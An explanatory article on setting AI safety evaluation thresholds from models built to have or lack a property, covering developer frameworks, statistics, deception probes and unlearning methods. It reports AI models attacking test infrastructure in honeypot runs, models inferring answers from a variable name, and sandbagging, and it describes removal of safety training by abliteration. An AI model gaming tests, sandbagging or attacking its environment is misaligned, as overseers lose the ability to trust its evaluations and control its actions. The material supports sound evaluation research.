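# Calibrating AI evaluation thresholds with interventions known to switch the target property

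## Evaluation thresholds and the idea of known cases

In AI safety, an evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside tester runs on a model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. The result is usually a number, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly or the share of conversations in which it lied. The developer then has to use that number to decide whether to release the model and whether to add extra safeguards. The threshold, which educational testers call a cut score, is the score at which the decision changes.

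Developers mostly take their thresholds from expert opinion or from the scores of human specialists. Another way to set a threshold is to deliberately give models the *target property* or remove it, then see where the scores of models with and without it divide. The target property is what the evaluation is meant to measure, which measurement theorists call the construct. It may be a dangerous ability, such as hazardous biological knowledge, or a disposition, such as a readiness to deceive.

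### How a score becomes a verdict

OpenAI's biology tests show the steps in unusual detail. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, defines two danger levels, High and Critical, in words. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A multiple-choice test can't measure this directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them with other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can ask for deeper studies before making a recommendation.

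The numbers are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. Four tests of laboratory know-how are relevant to the High level.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
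| Troubleshooting published protocols (108 questions) | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in every test except the tacit-knowledge test. For virology, the nearest available figure was 30.8% at the 78th percentile, which OpenAI rounded up. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. The company added that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people might still change the conclusion.

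High is defined in terms of helping novices, but the thresholds in the table are based on outscoring experts. The table does not connect the two. A model that troubleshoots as well as a good virologist could plausibly stand in for the virologist a novice lacks. However, the baseline study tested virologists, and it gives no example of a model that scores 29% and fails to help novices, or of one that scores 33% and succeeds.

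### What other thresholds rest on

At the Critical level, OpenAI bases its thresholds on expert opinion instead of human baselines. In one of the four current biology tests, a model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at a rank correlation of 0.600 on the advice of experts inside and outside the company. For the other three, it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case, and it described setting each of these thresholds as difficult. Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds.

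In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the company had concluded that the model was Critical. Neither announcement gives a cut-off score. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built a newer set. Its experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser without guidance. According to OpenAI, the model produced a working attack after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to produce one for the official release.

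A proxy score matters much less once a model has been observed doing the dangerous thing itself. Applying the definition still required judgement, because it refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the outside tester Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definitions may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being revised, but the September system card still applied the 2025 wording.

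Most of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* outline capability thresholds, though the other large laboratories put fewer numbers in theirs than OpenAI does. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are described in words, such as a model that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its most numerical criterion is for automated research, where one sign would be AI progress at twice the earlier rate, a comparison with past generations of models that doesn't involve a test score.

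Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and define a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability it would need to do so. "Alert thresholds" lie below that level and may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold as part of its response. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

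Comparison with earlier models is most useful for models behind the frontier. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe to release, it is probably safe too. This comparison is sensible and inexpensive to run, but it repeats any error in the earlier judgment, and it doesn't help once a model scores higher than all its predecessors. For that situation, the overview describes tests of specific bottlenecks identified by experts and, at greater expense, simulated attacks in which novices work through the core steps with and without the model. Such a simulation comes closest to measuring what OpenAI's definition of High describes.

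### Capability and propensity

The biology tests measure a *capability* (what a model can do), while deception tests mostly measure a *propensity* (what a model tends to do). The developer xAI once tied a release decision to a deception test, in a risk framework that promised quantitative thresholds (xAI, 2025). One threshold used MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states without that pressure. The dishonesty rate is based on the verdicts of a second model acting as judge. According to the rule as quoted in the critical LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI would accept a model for deployment if this rate was below 50%.

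The threshold of one in two is a round number, and nothing in the design of MASK justifies drawing the line between safe and dangerous at 50%. The rule was also easy to argue with. In the model card for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, xAI reasoned that the MASK results raised no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the rule contained no exception for intended use. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) lists deceiving the user among "concerning propensities", separately from "dual-use capabilities" such as hacking. It sets no number for deception there and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence.

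The distinction matters because capability and propensity tests fail in different ways. A capability test is meant to measure the model's best effort. One success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that it did not try. In the tacit-knowledge row of the table, Astra scores either 63.3%, below the threshold, or 90.0%, above it, depending only on how OpenAI counted refusals. Refusing is a propensity, and here it hid an unknown amount of capability.

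A propensity test has to capture the model's ordinary behaviour, which depends on the situation. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions without the usual safeguards. A different temptation might well have produced different rates.

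Deception involves both ability and propensity. A model may be able to lie convincingly but rarely do it, or it may lie often but badly, so a threshold for one property can't be used for the other. OpenAI defines sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, as an "ability and propensity". For AI systems in sensitive positions, Anthropic expects developers to argue from some combination of evidence, which may include signs that a model lacks the ability to commit sabotage unnoticed and signs that it lacks the propensity to deceive.

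### Why a percentage means little by itself

Suppose a new model scores 60% on a test of hazardous biology. On OpenAI's four tests for the High level, that score would clear three of the thresholds and miss the fourth by twenty points. The percentage mostly reflects how hard the questions are. The tester can begin to judge danger from it only when they also know how test-takers known to have the knowledge score.

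Human baselines partly meet this need. The virologists are known to have virological knowledge, so their scores anchor one end of the scale, but nobody in the table is known to lack that knowledge. A model can also earn marks in ways that no virologist would. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the test environment, rather than from any biology, that exactly one of the five candidates was correct. The tester would like a set of *models*, some of which have the knowledge and some of which lack it.

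### Two older ideas

Psychologists face the same difficulty because they can't observe an attitude or an aptitude directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to justify a test of something that has no direct measure. One of their methods is now called known-groups validity. If theory implies that two groups differ in the property, the test should separate them. Their example was a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its makers had checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. If the two groups had scored alike, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt.

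Cronbach and Meehl also warned against trusting a scale of approval of church that perfectly separates attenders from non-attenders, and their warning still applies. Going to church is not the same as approving of it, so the two groups' scores should overlap somewhat. If they don't, the scale might be measuring attendance.

Known-groups validity shows whether a test responds to the property, but it does not supply a pass mark. Examination boards need one, and in high-stakes testing they have to justify it with evidence. Many ask a panel of experts to estimate, for each question, what share of barely competent candidates would answer correctly, and then add up the estimates to get the pass mark. This is called the Angoff method, and OpenAI's expert surveys loosely resemble it. The method's weakness is that even experts are often overconfident in such estimates.

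The contrasting-groups method starts from the candidates instead. For example, a board that certifies network technicians might ask supervisors to sort 200 technicians they have watched at work, without seeing any exam results. The supervisors judge 100 to be competent and 100 to be not yet competent. All 200 sit the exam. Most of the competent group score between 60 and 90, most of the others score between 35 and 72, and the two distributions cross at 67. That is the natural pass mark, because a technician who scores above it is more likely to belong to the competent group than to the other. A board that worries more about certifying a bad technician than about failing a good one will set the mark higher, and there are several formulas for choosing the exact point.

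Exam boards find the method awkward because they must find people whose competence someone has already judged and persuade them to sit the exam. An AI developer avoids this problem because it can create models known to have or lack the target property.

### Switches, on-cases, off-cases and gaps

A *switch* is an intervention intended to turn the target property on or off while leaving everything else unchanged. For biological knowledge, a developer might train two copies of a model on the same material, except that the virology papers are left out for one copy. For deception, a tester might secretly instruct a model to mislead its user and then run the same model without the instruction. An *on-case* is a model, or a model in a given condition, that is known or built to have the property, and an *off-case* is one known or built to lack it. In these examples, the copy trained on the virology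 papers and the model instructed to mislead are on-cases.

The tester then runs the evaluation on all of them. Suppose the off-cases for biology score between 25% and 32% and the on-cases between 55% and 70%. The empty range from 32% to 55% is the *gap*, a range of scores with few or no cases of either kind. Any threshold inside it sorts these models correctly, and a new model at 60% scores like the models that have the knowledge. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, either the test does not detect the property or the switch did not work, and the tester cannot determine which from the scores alone.

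Capabilities and propensities require different interventions. An intervention that creates an off-case for hazardous knowledge must remove what the model can do even when it tries its hardest, so training it to refuse is not enough. An intervention that creates an off-case for deception must change the model's inclination to deceive without reducing its skill at lying, because otherwise a model that lies badly could be mistaken for an honest one.

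A gap between the scores of the on-cases and off-cases shows that the test detects the property, but the scores cannot determine how much of the property is too much. The on-cases that score 55% to 70% have some virology knowledge, but they might still be useless to anyone planning an attack. The right threshold also depends on how people will get access to the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the capability scores which trigger concern should be set more conservatively for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. Two developers could therefore find the same gap using the same test and cases, and have good reason to choose different thresholds.

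None of the thresholds described above comes from switched models, though some developer may have published one that does. Some parts of this approach are already in use. OpenAI ran several of the Critical biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse. This in effect switches off a propensity in order to see a capability, but OpenAI used the variant to get a more accurate score and took the threshold from experts. xAI includes model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted trait, among the evaluation methods it may use, but does not connect them to any cut-off.

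## Computing a threshold from known on-cases and off-cases

Computing a threshold from switched models takes some arithmetic, but most of the work is building cases whose on or off status the tester can trust. A careful tester chooses an intervention that switches the property, uses it to make matched pairs, measures its side effects and confirms that it worked. The tester then scores the cases, sets the threshold and tries it on cases that weren't used to set it.

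### Building the cases

The switch should change the target property by roughly the amount that worries the tester. For a developer worried about expert virology, leaving only the virology papers out of the training data is about right. Comparing against a model that has never seen any biology would give a much wider gap, but a threshold in the middle of that gap would mostly detect school biology, and the accuracy figures would overstate how well the test works. Medical researchers call this error spectrum bias.

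Each on-case needs an off-case that matches it in everything else, including the base model, the amount of training, the questions and the scoring. If the on-cases are mostly large models and the off-cases mostly small ones, the tester will end up with a threshold for size. For deception, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) paired two samples for each trivia question, one under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) encouraging honesty and one under a prompt encouraging lies. It used 64 prompts of each kind, which makes it harder for a lie detector to succeed by recognising one phrase. Small differences in wording can matter a lot. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites experiments in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

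Comparing paired versions of a model, one with the property and one without, shows the switch's effect, but a new model has no paired version, so the tester has to judge its raw score. Suppose a switch always adds ten percentage points, raising base model A from 30% to 40% and base model B from 45% to 55%. No single threshold separates the on-cases from the off-cases, because A scores lower with the property than B does without it. The tester therefore needs pairs from several base models and a threshold that works despite the differences between them.

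A switch can also damage abilities it isn't meant to change. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, can make the model worse at reading questions or reasoning, which lowers its biology score for reasons unrelated to biology. To measure this damage, the tester runs a *sham intervention*, which applies the same procedure to irrelevant content. For example, the tester might make a copy of the model unlearn the history of ceramics, using the same method and number of training steps. Suppose the original model scores 58% on the biology test, the sham copy 52%, and the copy without virology 33%. Of the 25 points lost, roughly six come from the procedure and 19 from the missing virology. The sham copy still has the virology knowledge, so it counts as an on-case, and it is a fairer one than the original model because its damage is similar to the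 off-case's. If the switch instead adds a property by fine-tuning, the sham copy lacks the property and serves as an off-case.

### Checking that the switch worked

A *manipulation check* is evidence, separate from the test under calibration, that the switch changed the target property. The idea comes from psychology, where an experimenter who shows people a frightening video also measures how anxious they became. According to *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, a check can also test whether the treatment left other attributes unchanged. For a multiple-choice virology test, the tester might check the switch with open-ended laboratory questions. A model has to know the truth to lie about it, so Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

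Experimenters often skip this step. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites Chester and Lasko's count of 348 manipulations from a leading social psychology journal. Only a third came with a check, and 48% rested on face validity alone, which means that the manipulation looked right and the experimenters offered no further evidence.

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a manipulation check can amplify or undo the effect of the manipulation, and that passing it does not rule out some other difference between the groups. AI testers can mostly avoid the first problem by running the check in a separate conversation, since an ordinary model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. This does not solve the second problem, which is one more reason to build the sham copy.

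Identifying on-cases for deception is circular because showing that a model believes one thing while stating another is already a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out. The on-cases will therefore tend to be lies that somebody could already detect.

### Placing the threshold

The tester now scores every case under the same conditions, with the same tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. For any candidate threshold, two shares describe the result:

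sensitivity = share of on-cases that score at or above the threshold

false positive rate = share of off-cases that score at or above the threshold

The on-cases that fall below the threshold are misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases misses, so the tester needs a rule for trading one against the other. The simplest is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950:

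J = sensitivity − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect threshold and 0 for a useless one. It changes only when moving the threshold reclassifies a case, so the tester can calculate J at each score where that happens and choose the score with the highest J. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written posts about disasters, uses this rule and two stricter ones, which maximize sensitivity while keeping the false positive rate to at most 5% and at most 1%, respectively. The researchers then applied all three thresholds unchanged to new data.

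If a clean gap separates the on-case scores from the off-case scores, J equals 1 at every threshold inside it, so maximizing J does not determine a single threshold. The midpoint is a natural choice, although nothing in the data favours it over other points in the gap.

Suppose instead that the off-case and on-case scores each follow a normal distribution (bell curve), with means of 0.35 and 0.55 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.04 for both. J is highest where the curves cross, at the midpoint of 0.45. That point is 2.5 SDs from each mean, so it misclassifies about 0.6% of the cases in each group.

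### Costs and base rates

A midpoint treats the two error rates alike, but a developer may care much more about missing a dangerous model than about delaying a harmless one. The number of dangerous models also matters. Let p be the share of on-cases among the models that the test will meet in use. When a model gets a particular score, the tester can compare two expected costs. Calling the model "off" risks a miss, and that risk grows with p, with the cost of a miss and with how common the score is among on-cases. Calling it "on" risks a false alarm, and that risk grows with 1 − p, with the cost of a false alarm and with how common the score is among off-cases. "On" is the cheaper call when

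likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm] / [p × cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is the on-curve's height at that score divided by the off-curve's height. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses an equivalent formula to set liver stiffness cut-offs for deciding whom to treat, with the harm and benefit of treatment in place of the two costs.

For two bell curves with the same SD, the rule gives an exact threshold:

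threshold = midpoint + SD² × ln(right-hand side of the rule) / (difference between the means)

If 5% of models have the property and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the threshold rises from 0.45 to about 0.474. If a miss is instead 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side drops to 0.095 and the threshold to about 0.431. The table shows the results of applying each threshold to 1,000 models, of which 50 have the property.

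| Rule | Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate | Expected misses (of 50) | Expected false alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, or highest J | 0.450 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Equal costs | 0.474 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A miss costs 200 times as much | 0.431 | 0.15% | 2.1% | 0.07 | 20 |

The threshold in the equal-costs row misses one more model but avoids five false alarms. That tradeoff looks reckless for a safety test, but it follows from weighting the two errors equally when on-cases are rare.

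Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that choosing the threshold with the highest J implicitly assumes a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the proportion of on-cases. At p = 25%, a miss is treated as three times as bad as a false alarm, and at p = 75%, a false alarm is treated as three times as bad as a miss. In the example above, where p = 5%, the midpoint is the right threshold for someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would choose that ratio deliberately, and it would change if on-cases became more common, even if nobody's view of the harm had changed.

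Smits recommends stating the cost ratio openly and says that a rough indication of which error is worse will do. If a test is so new that neither the costs nor p is clear, Smits would not set a cut-off. The developer can instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random on-case scores above a random off-case, which does not depend on a threshold. This advice is hard for AI developers to follow because they have to decide about a particular new model, so p is somebody's judgement of how likely that model is to have the property. The property's frequency among older models is a poor guide when each generation is more capable than the last.

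This uncertainty matters less when the groups are farther apart. Because the formula takes a logarithm, a 200-fold change in the cost ratio moves the threshold in the example by only 0.042. If the means were 0.08 apart, with the same SD, the same change would move it by 0.106, which is more than the distance between the means. When the groups are that close, the verdict on many models depends almost entirely on the cost ratio someone chooses.

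### A stricter standard from drug screening

Laboratories that screen chemicals for new drugs also calibrate their tests on known positive and negative samples. They often summarise the separation with the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (SD of on-cases + SD of off-cases) / |mean of on-cases − mean of off-cases|

The formula takes the distance between the two means, subtracts three SDs for each group, and expresses the remainder as a fraction of that distance. At zero, the three-SD bands around the means just touch. *Mathematical modeling of the microtubule detyrosination/tyrosination cycle for cell-based drug screening design* describes the separation as large from 0.5 upwards, small between 0 and 0.5, and absent below 0. ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, recommends an absolute minimum of 0.5.

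The worked example has a Z′ of 1 − 3 × 0.08/0.20 = −0.2. A drug laboratory would reject it, even though a midpoint threshold misclassifies only about six cases in a thousand. The standard is so strict because drug laboratories test so many compounds. In a screen of 100,000, a false positive rate of 0.6% would produce about 600 false leads, and there may be only a handful of real ones. A developer who evaluates a few models a year can accept a much lower Z′. A lie detector run on every reply from a deployed model is closer to a drug screen, so the stricter standard makes sense there.

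The cut-off is not absolute, even in biology. According to ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* page, gene-silencing screens often stay below 0.5 even under the best conditions and have still been productive. The facility also observes that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs with controls. AI testers should probably expect the same drop, since their on-cases and off-cases are controls too.

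### How few models limit the claim

The 0.6% error rates above come from assumed curves. A tester with ten off-cases can't check the tails of a curve and has little more than a count. If none of the ten scores above the threshold, the observed false positive rate is zero, but a test with a true rate of 26% would still produce ten clean results about one time in twenty. The upper 95% limit after n clean cases is

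1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is above 30. To support a false positive rate of 1%, the tester needs about 300 off-cases without a single false positive. No developer is likely to train 300 versions of a frontier model for this purpose.

The threshold is also uncertain. With ten models in each group of the worked example, chance alone could move the estimated midpoint by about 0.018 in either direction, almost as far as the 200-to-1 cost ratio moved the threshold.

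Some testers avoid curves and use the highest off-case score as the threshold. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a way to carry hidden evidence in generated text, sets its threshold at the highest score among 512 calibration cases with no hidden signal. Another case of the same kind has at most a 1 in 513 chance of exceeding it. With ten off-cases, the chance would be at most 1 in 11. But that is an average over many possible calibrations, and one time in twenty, a set of ten would produce a threshold that new off-cases exceed more than 26% of the time.

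All of these limits assume that later cases resemble the calibration cases. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a safety filter for AI agents raised no alarms in 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models, which would support a limit of about 1.6% on the false-alarm rate. When the request templates and source formats changed, the filter raised false alarms on 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

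### Why thousands of answers are still one model

Asking more questions does not make up for a shortage of models, because all of one model's answers come from the same weights and training history. If ten models answer 1,000 questions each, a standard formula that treats the 10,000 answers as independent gives error bars that are too small. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from that model's outputs, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Statisticians call treating them that way pseudoreplication, and Lin lists it among the common failures in research on language models.

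*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per model, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. If ρ is 0.5 and n is 1,000, the design effect is about 500, so the 10,000 answers carry as much information about models in general as 20 independent ones. Even asking a million questions per model would not raise that figure above 20. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the unit is a prompt with all its paraphrases and answers. Counting every answer separately would have made the sample size for one measurement look more than a hundred times larger.

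Adding questions makes the estimate of each model's score more precise but doesn't reduce the spread between models. With 1,000 questions, a score of 35% is accurate to within about three percentage points, and with 10,000, to within about one. Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model also don't count as ten independent models, because they share nearly all of their training.

What counts as one case depends on the claim. To claim that one model's honest replies rarely trigger a lie detector, a tester can count each reply as a case, and 300 replies are easy to collect. To claim that honest models rarely trigger it, the tester has to count each model as a case. Even then, the standard corrections work poorly for small groups. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests with a nominal error rate of 5% err 8% to 12% of the time.

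### Midpoint thresholds on 14 models

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, calibrated a test for whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The test uses pairs of prompts that are similar except for the harm, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It measures how many standard deviations separate the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt) on the harmful prompts from those on the harmless ones. Safety training tends to increase this separation, so a low score suggests that the training has been removed.

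Messenger used 14 existing, publicly available models instead of building on-cases specially. Seven had ordinary instruction training, which normally includes safety training, and two were base models without it. Two were "abliterated", meaning the internal direction associated with refusing had been edited out, and three were fine-tunes advertised as uncensored. Messenger based two cut-offs on the midpoints between the groups. Models scoring above 3.5 were classed as having intact safety training, those below 2.0 as having none, and those in between as having a weakened form.

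To test the cut-offs, Messenger held out each model in turn, recalculated the midpoints from the other 13 and classified the model that was left out. The result was right for 10 of the 14. The upper cut-off moved between 2.97 and 4.55 depending on which model was missing, which is uncomfortable, because five of the seven instruction-trained models score between 4.55 and 5.67. These are the four failures:

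| Model | Label | Score | Verdict when held out | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Intact | 1.39 | None | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | Weakened | 3.33 | None | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | Weakened | 4.54 | Intact | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.45 | Intact | 97% |

The last column, a manipulation check, comes from 20 harmful requests that Messenger put to every model. The results suggest that the labels were wrong for Mistral, which complied with almost everything despite its instruction training, and for the abliterated Llama, where "weakened" understates the change. The test would have looked better on these two models if the labels had been based on behaviour from the start.

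The test fails on Gemma and DarkIdol. The edit to Gemma rotated the refusal direction without bringing the harmful and harmless prompts closer together, and the changes to DarkIdol altered its behaviour but not the structure that the test measures. A different threshold would not help, because one high enough to catch DarkIdol would also fail four of the instruction-trained models that now pass. A second check, which compares a model with a clean copy from the same family, catches Gemma but still misses DarkIdol.

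Ten out of 14 is also weak evidence about models in general. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 92%, and a tester who called every model intact would have scored 7 out of 14. The individual scores are noisy as well. When Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs behind each score, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 SDs wide, and 62% of the intervals included the cut-off of 3.5.

The hold-out test was fairly easy. When the abliterated Llama was held out, the calibration set still included its unmodified parent and DarkIdol, another descendant of that parent. Leaving out a whole family would be a harder test. Messenger says that an estimate for models in general would need an independent set of models and newly written prompt pairs.

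### A threshold from honest text alone

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a deception probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a deception score. A reply's score is the average over its tokens. They set the threshold from honest text alone, at the level that about 1% of honest replies should exceed. This is practical because honest replies are plentiful and convincing lies are hard to collect. The tester chooses the false positive rate directly, then measures the sensitivity by running the probe on lies.

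The probe reportedly detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it and could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all honest replies, instead of the 99th percentile of reply scores, as the described method required. Correcting this lowered detection on the Roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

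The two percentiles can differ when replies vary in length. Suppose there are 95 honest replies of 200 tokens each and five of five tokens each, and the short ones score high. The short replies make up 5% of the replies but only about 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold at the 99th percentile of tokens can therefore fall below the scores of all five, making the true false positive rate 5%. Cooney and colleagues do not say whether reply length was the cause here. But their corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher than the old one, which means the old one was flagging more than 1% of honest replies.

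The probe ranks replies the same way under either calculation, so its AUROC is also the same, and someone who looked only at the AUROC would not have noticed the mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found the choice of threshold unstable. Small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, caused large swings in the share of lies detected.

Even when computed correctly, a 1% false positive rate describes only the kind of text used to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues calibrated their own version of the detector on answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. On models trained to lie, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely above chance, despite an AUROC of 0.75. The scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold was poorly placed to distinguish them. Everyday answers are easy off-cases for a detector meant to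 be used on models questioned about their secrets. The same researchers also wrote control questions for the models trained to lie, and these provide harder off-cases. For example, a model trained to hide what it knows about the user's gender is also asked whether it knows the user's age, which it can truthfully deny.

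## Removing a capability: unlearning and filtered training data

To make an off-case for hazardous knowledge, researchers mainly either apply unlearning to a finished model or leave the relevant documents out of the training data from the start. Unlearning takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a new model. However, an unlearned model may still have the knowledge without showing it, in which case it isn't an off-case.

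Much of this research relies on WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. To keep the quiz safe to publish, its writers asked about material close to dangerous knowledge and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. The two models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. Li and colleagues say a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They caution that a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

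### Representation misdirection

The unlearning method that researchers most often use for comparison is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which also comes from Li and colleagues. It needs a "forget set" of text on the hazardous subject, a "retain set" of ordinary text and a frozen copy of the original model. The researcher picks one layer of the model and a random direction, u, in the space of that layer's activations. Training then minimises a loss with two parts, which Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write in essentially this form:

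loss = a × ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + b × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being changed and h₀ for those of the frozen copy, c sets how far to push the activations, and a and b balance the two parts. The first part pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the hazardous subject comes up.

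*The WMDP Benchmark* also describes a variant called CUT, which replaces the random direction with one meant to represent ignorance. The researchers computed this direction by taking the activations for "You are a novice at [subject]" and subtracting those for "You are an expert at [subject]". CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, and that of Yi-34B, a larger model, from 76.3% to 30.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points, respectively.

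The loss only rewards the model for moving its activations at one layer, so the facts can stay in the weights even though the method looks like an excellent switch. Dang and colleagues conclude that such methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. They also found that a single word from the forget set can disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question. There would be no reason to expect this from a model trained without any virology text.

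Unlearning also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues' model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost introductory virology, which they had wanted to preserve. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, applied RMU to three models and built a tool to predict which other subjects would suffer, because these are hard to guess. GPT-4o did much worse than the tool when asked to name the affected subjects from general knowledge.

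This disruption is likely to make the gap look too wide to someone setting a threshold. A model that only lacks knowledge of virology can still rule out implausible options and score above 25%, but a misdirected model may also lose that skill on virology questions and fall to near chance.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had a different purpose. They wanted to stop a model from completing a harmful reply even after a user had got past its training to refuse. Circuit breaking also works on activations, but it doesn't need a random target. It compares the changed model's activations on harmful text with the original model's activations on the same text, and trains until the two are at right angles:

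rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between h(harmful text) and h₀(harmful text))

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the maximum stops training from pushing the similarity below 0. A second term protects the model's performance on ordinary text, as in RMU. Its weight starts at zero and rises until the two terms count equally.

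The method reduced the average success rate of attacks on one Llama model from 38.1% to 3.8%. This rate measures what the model outputs, so it doesn't show whether the model still contains the underlying knowledge. In the version Zou and colleagues describe, the training adjusts small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the old model is still there in a fairly literal sense.

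### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To filter the training data, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every document in the training set that contained at least two of these terms.

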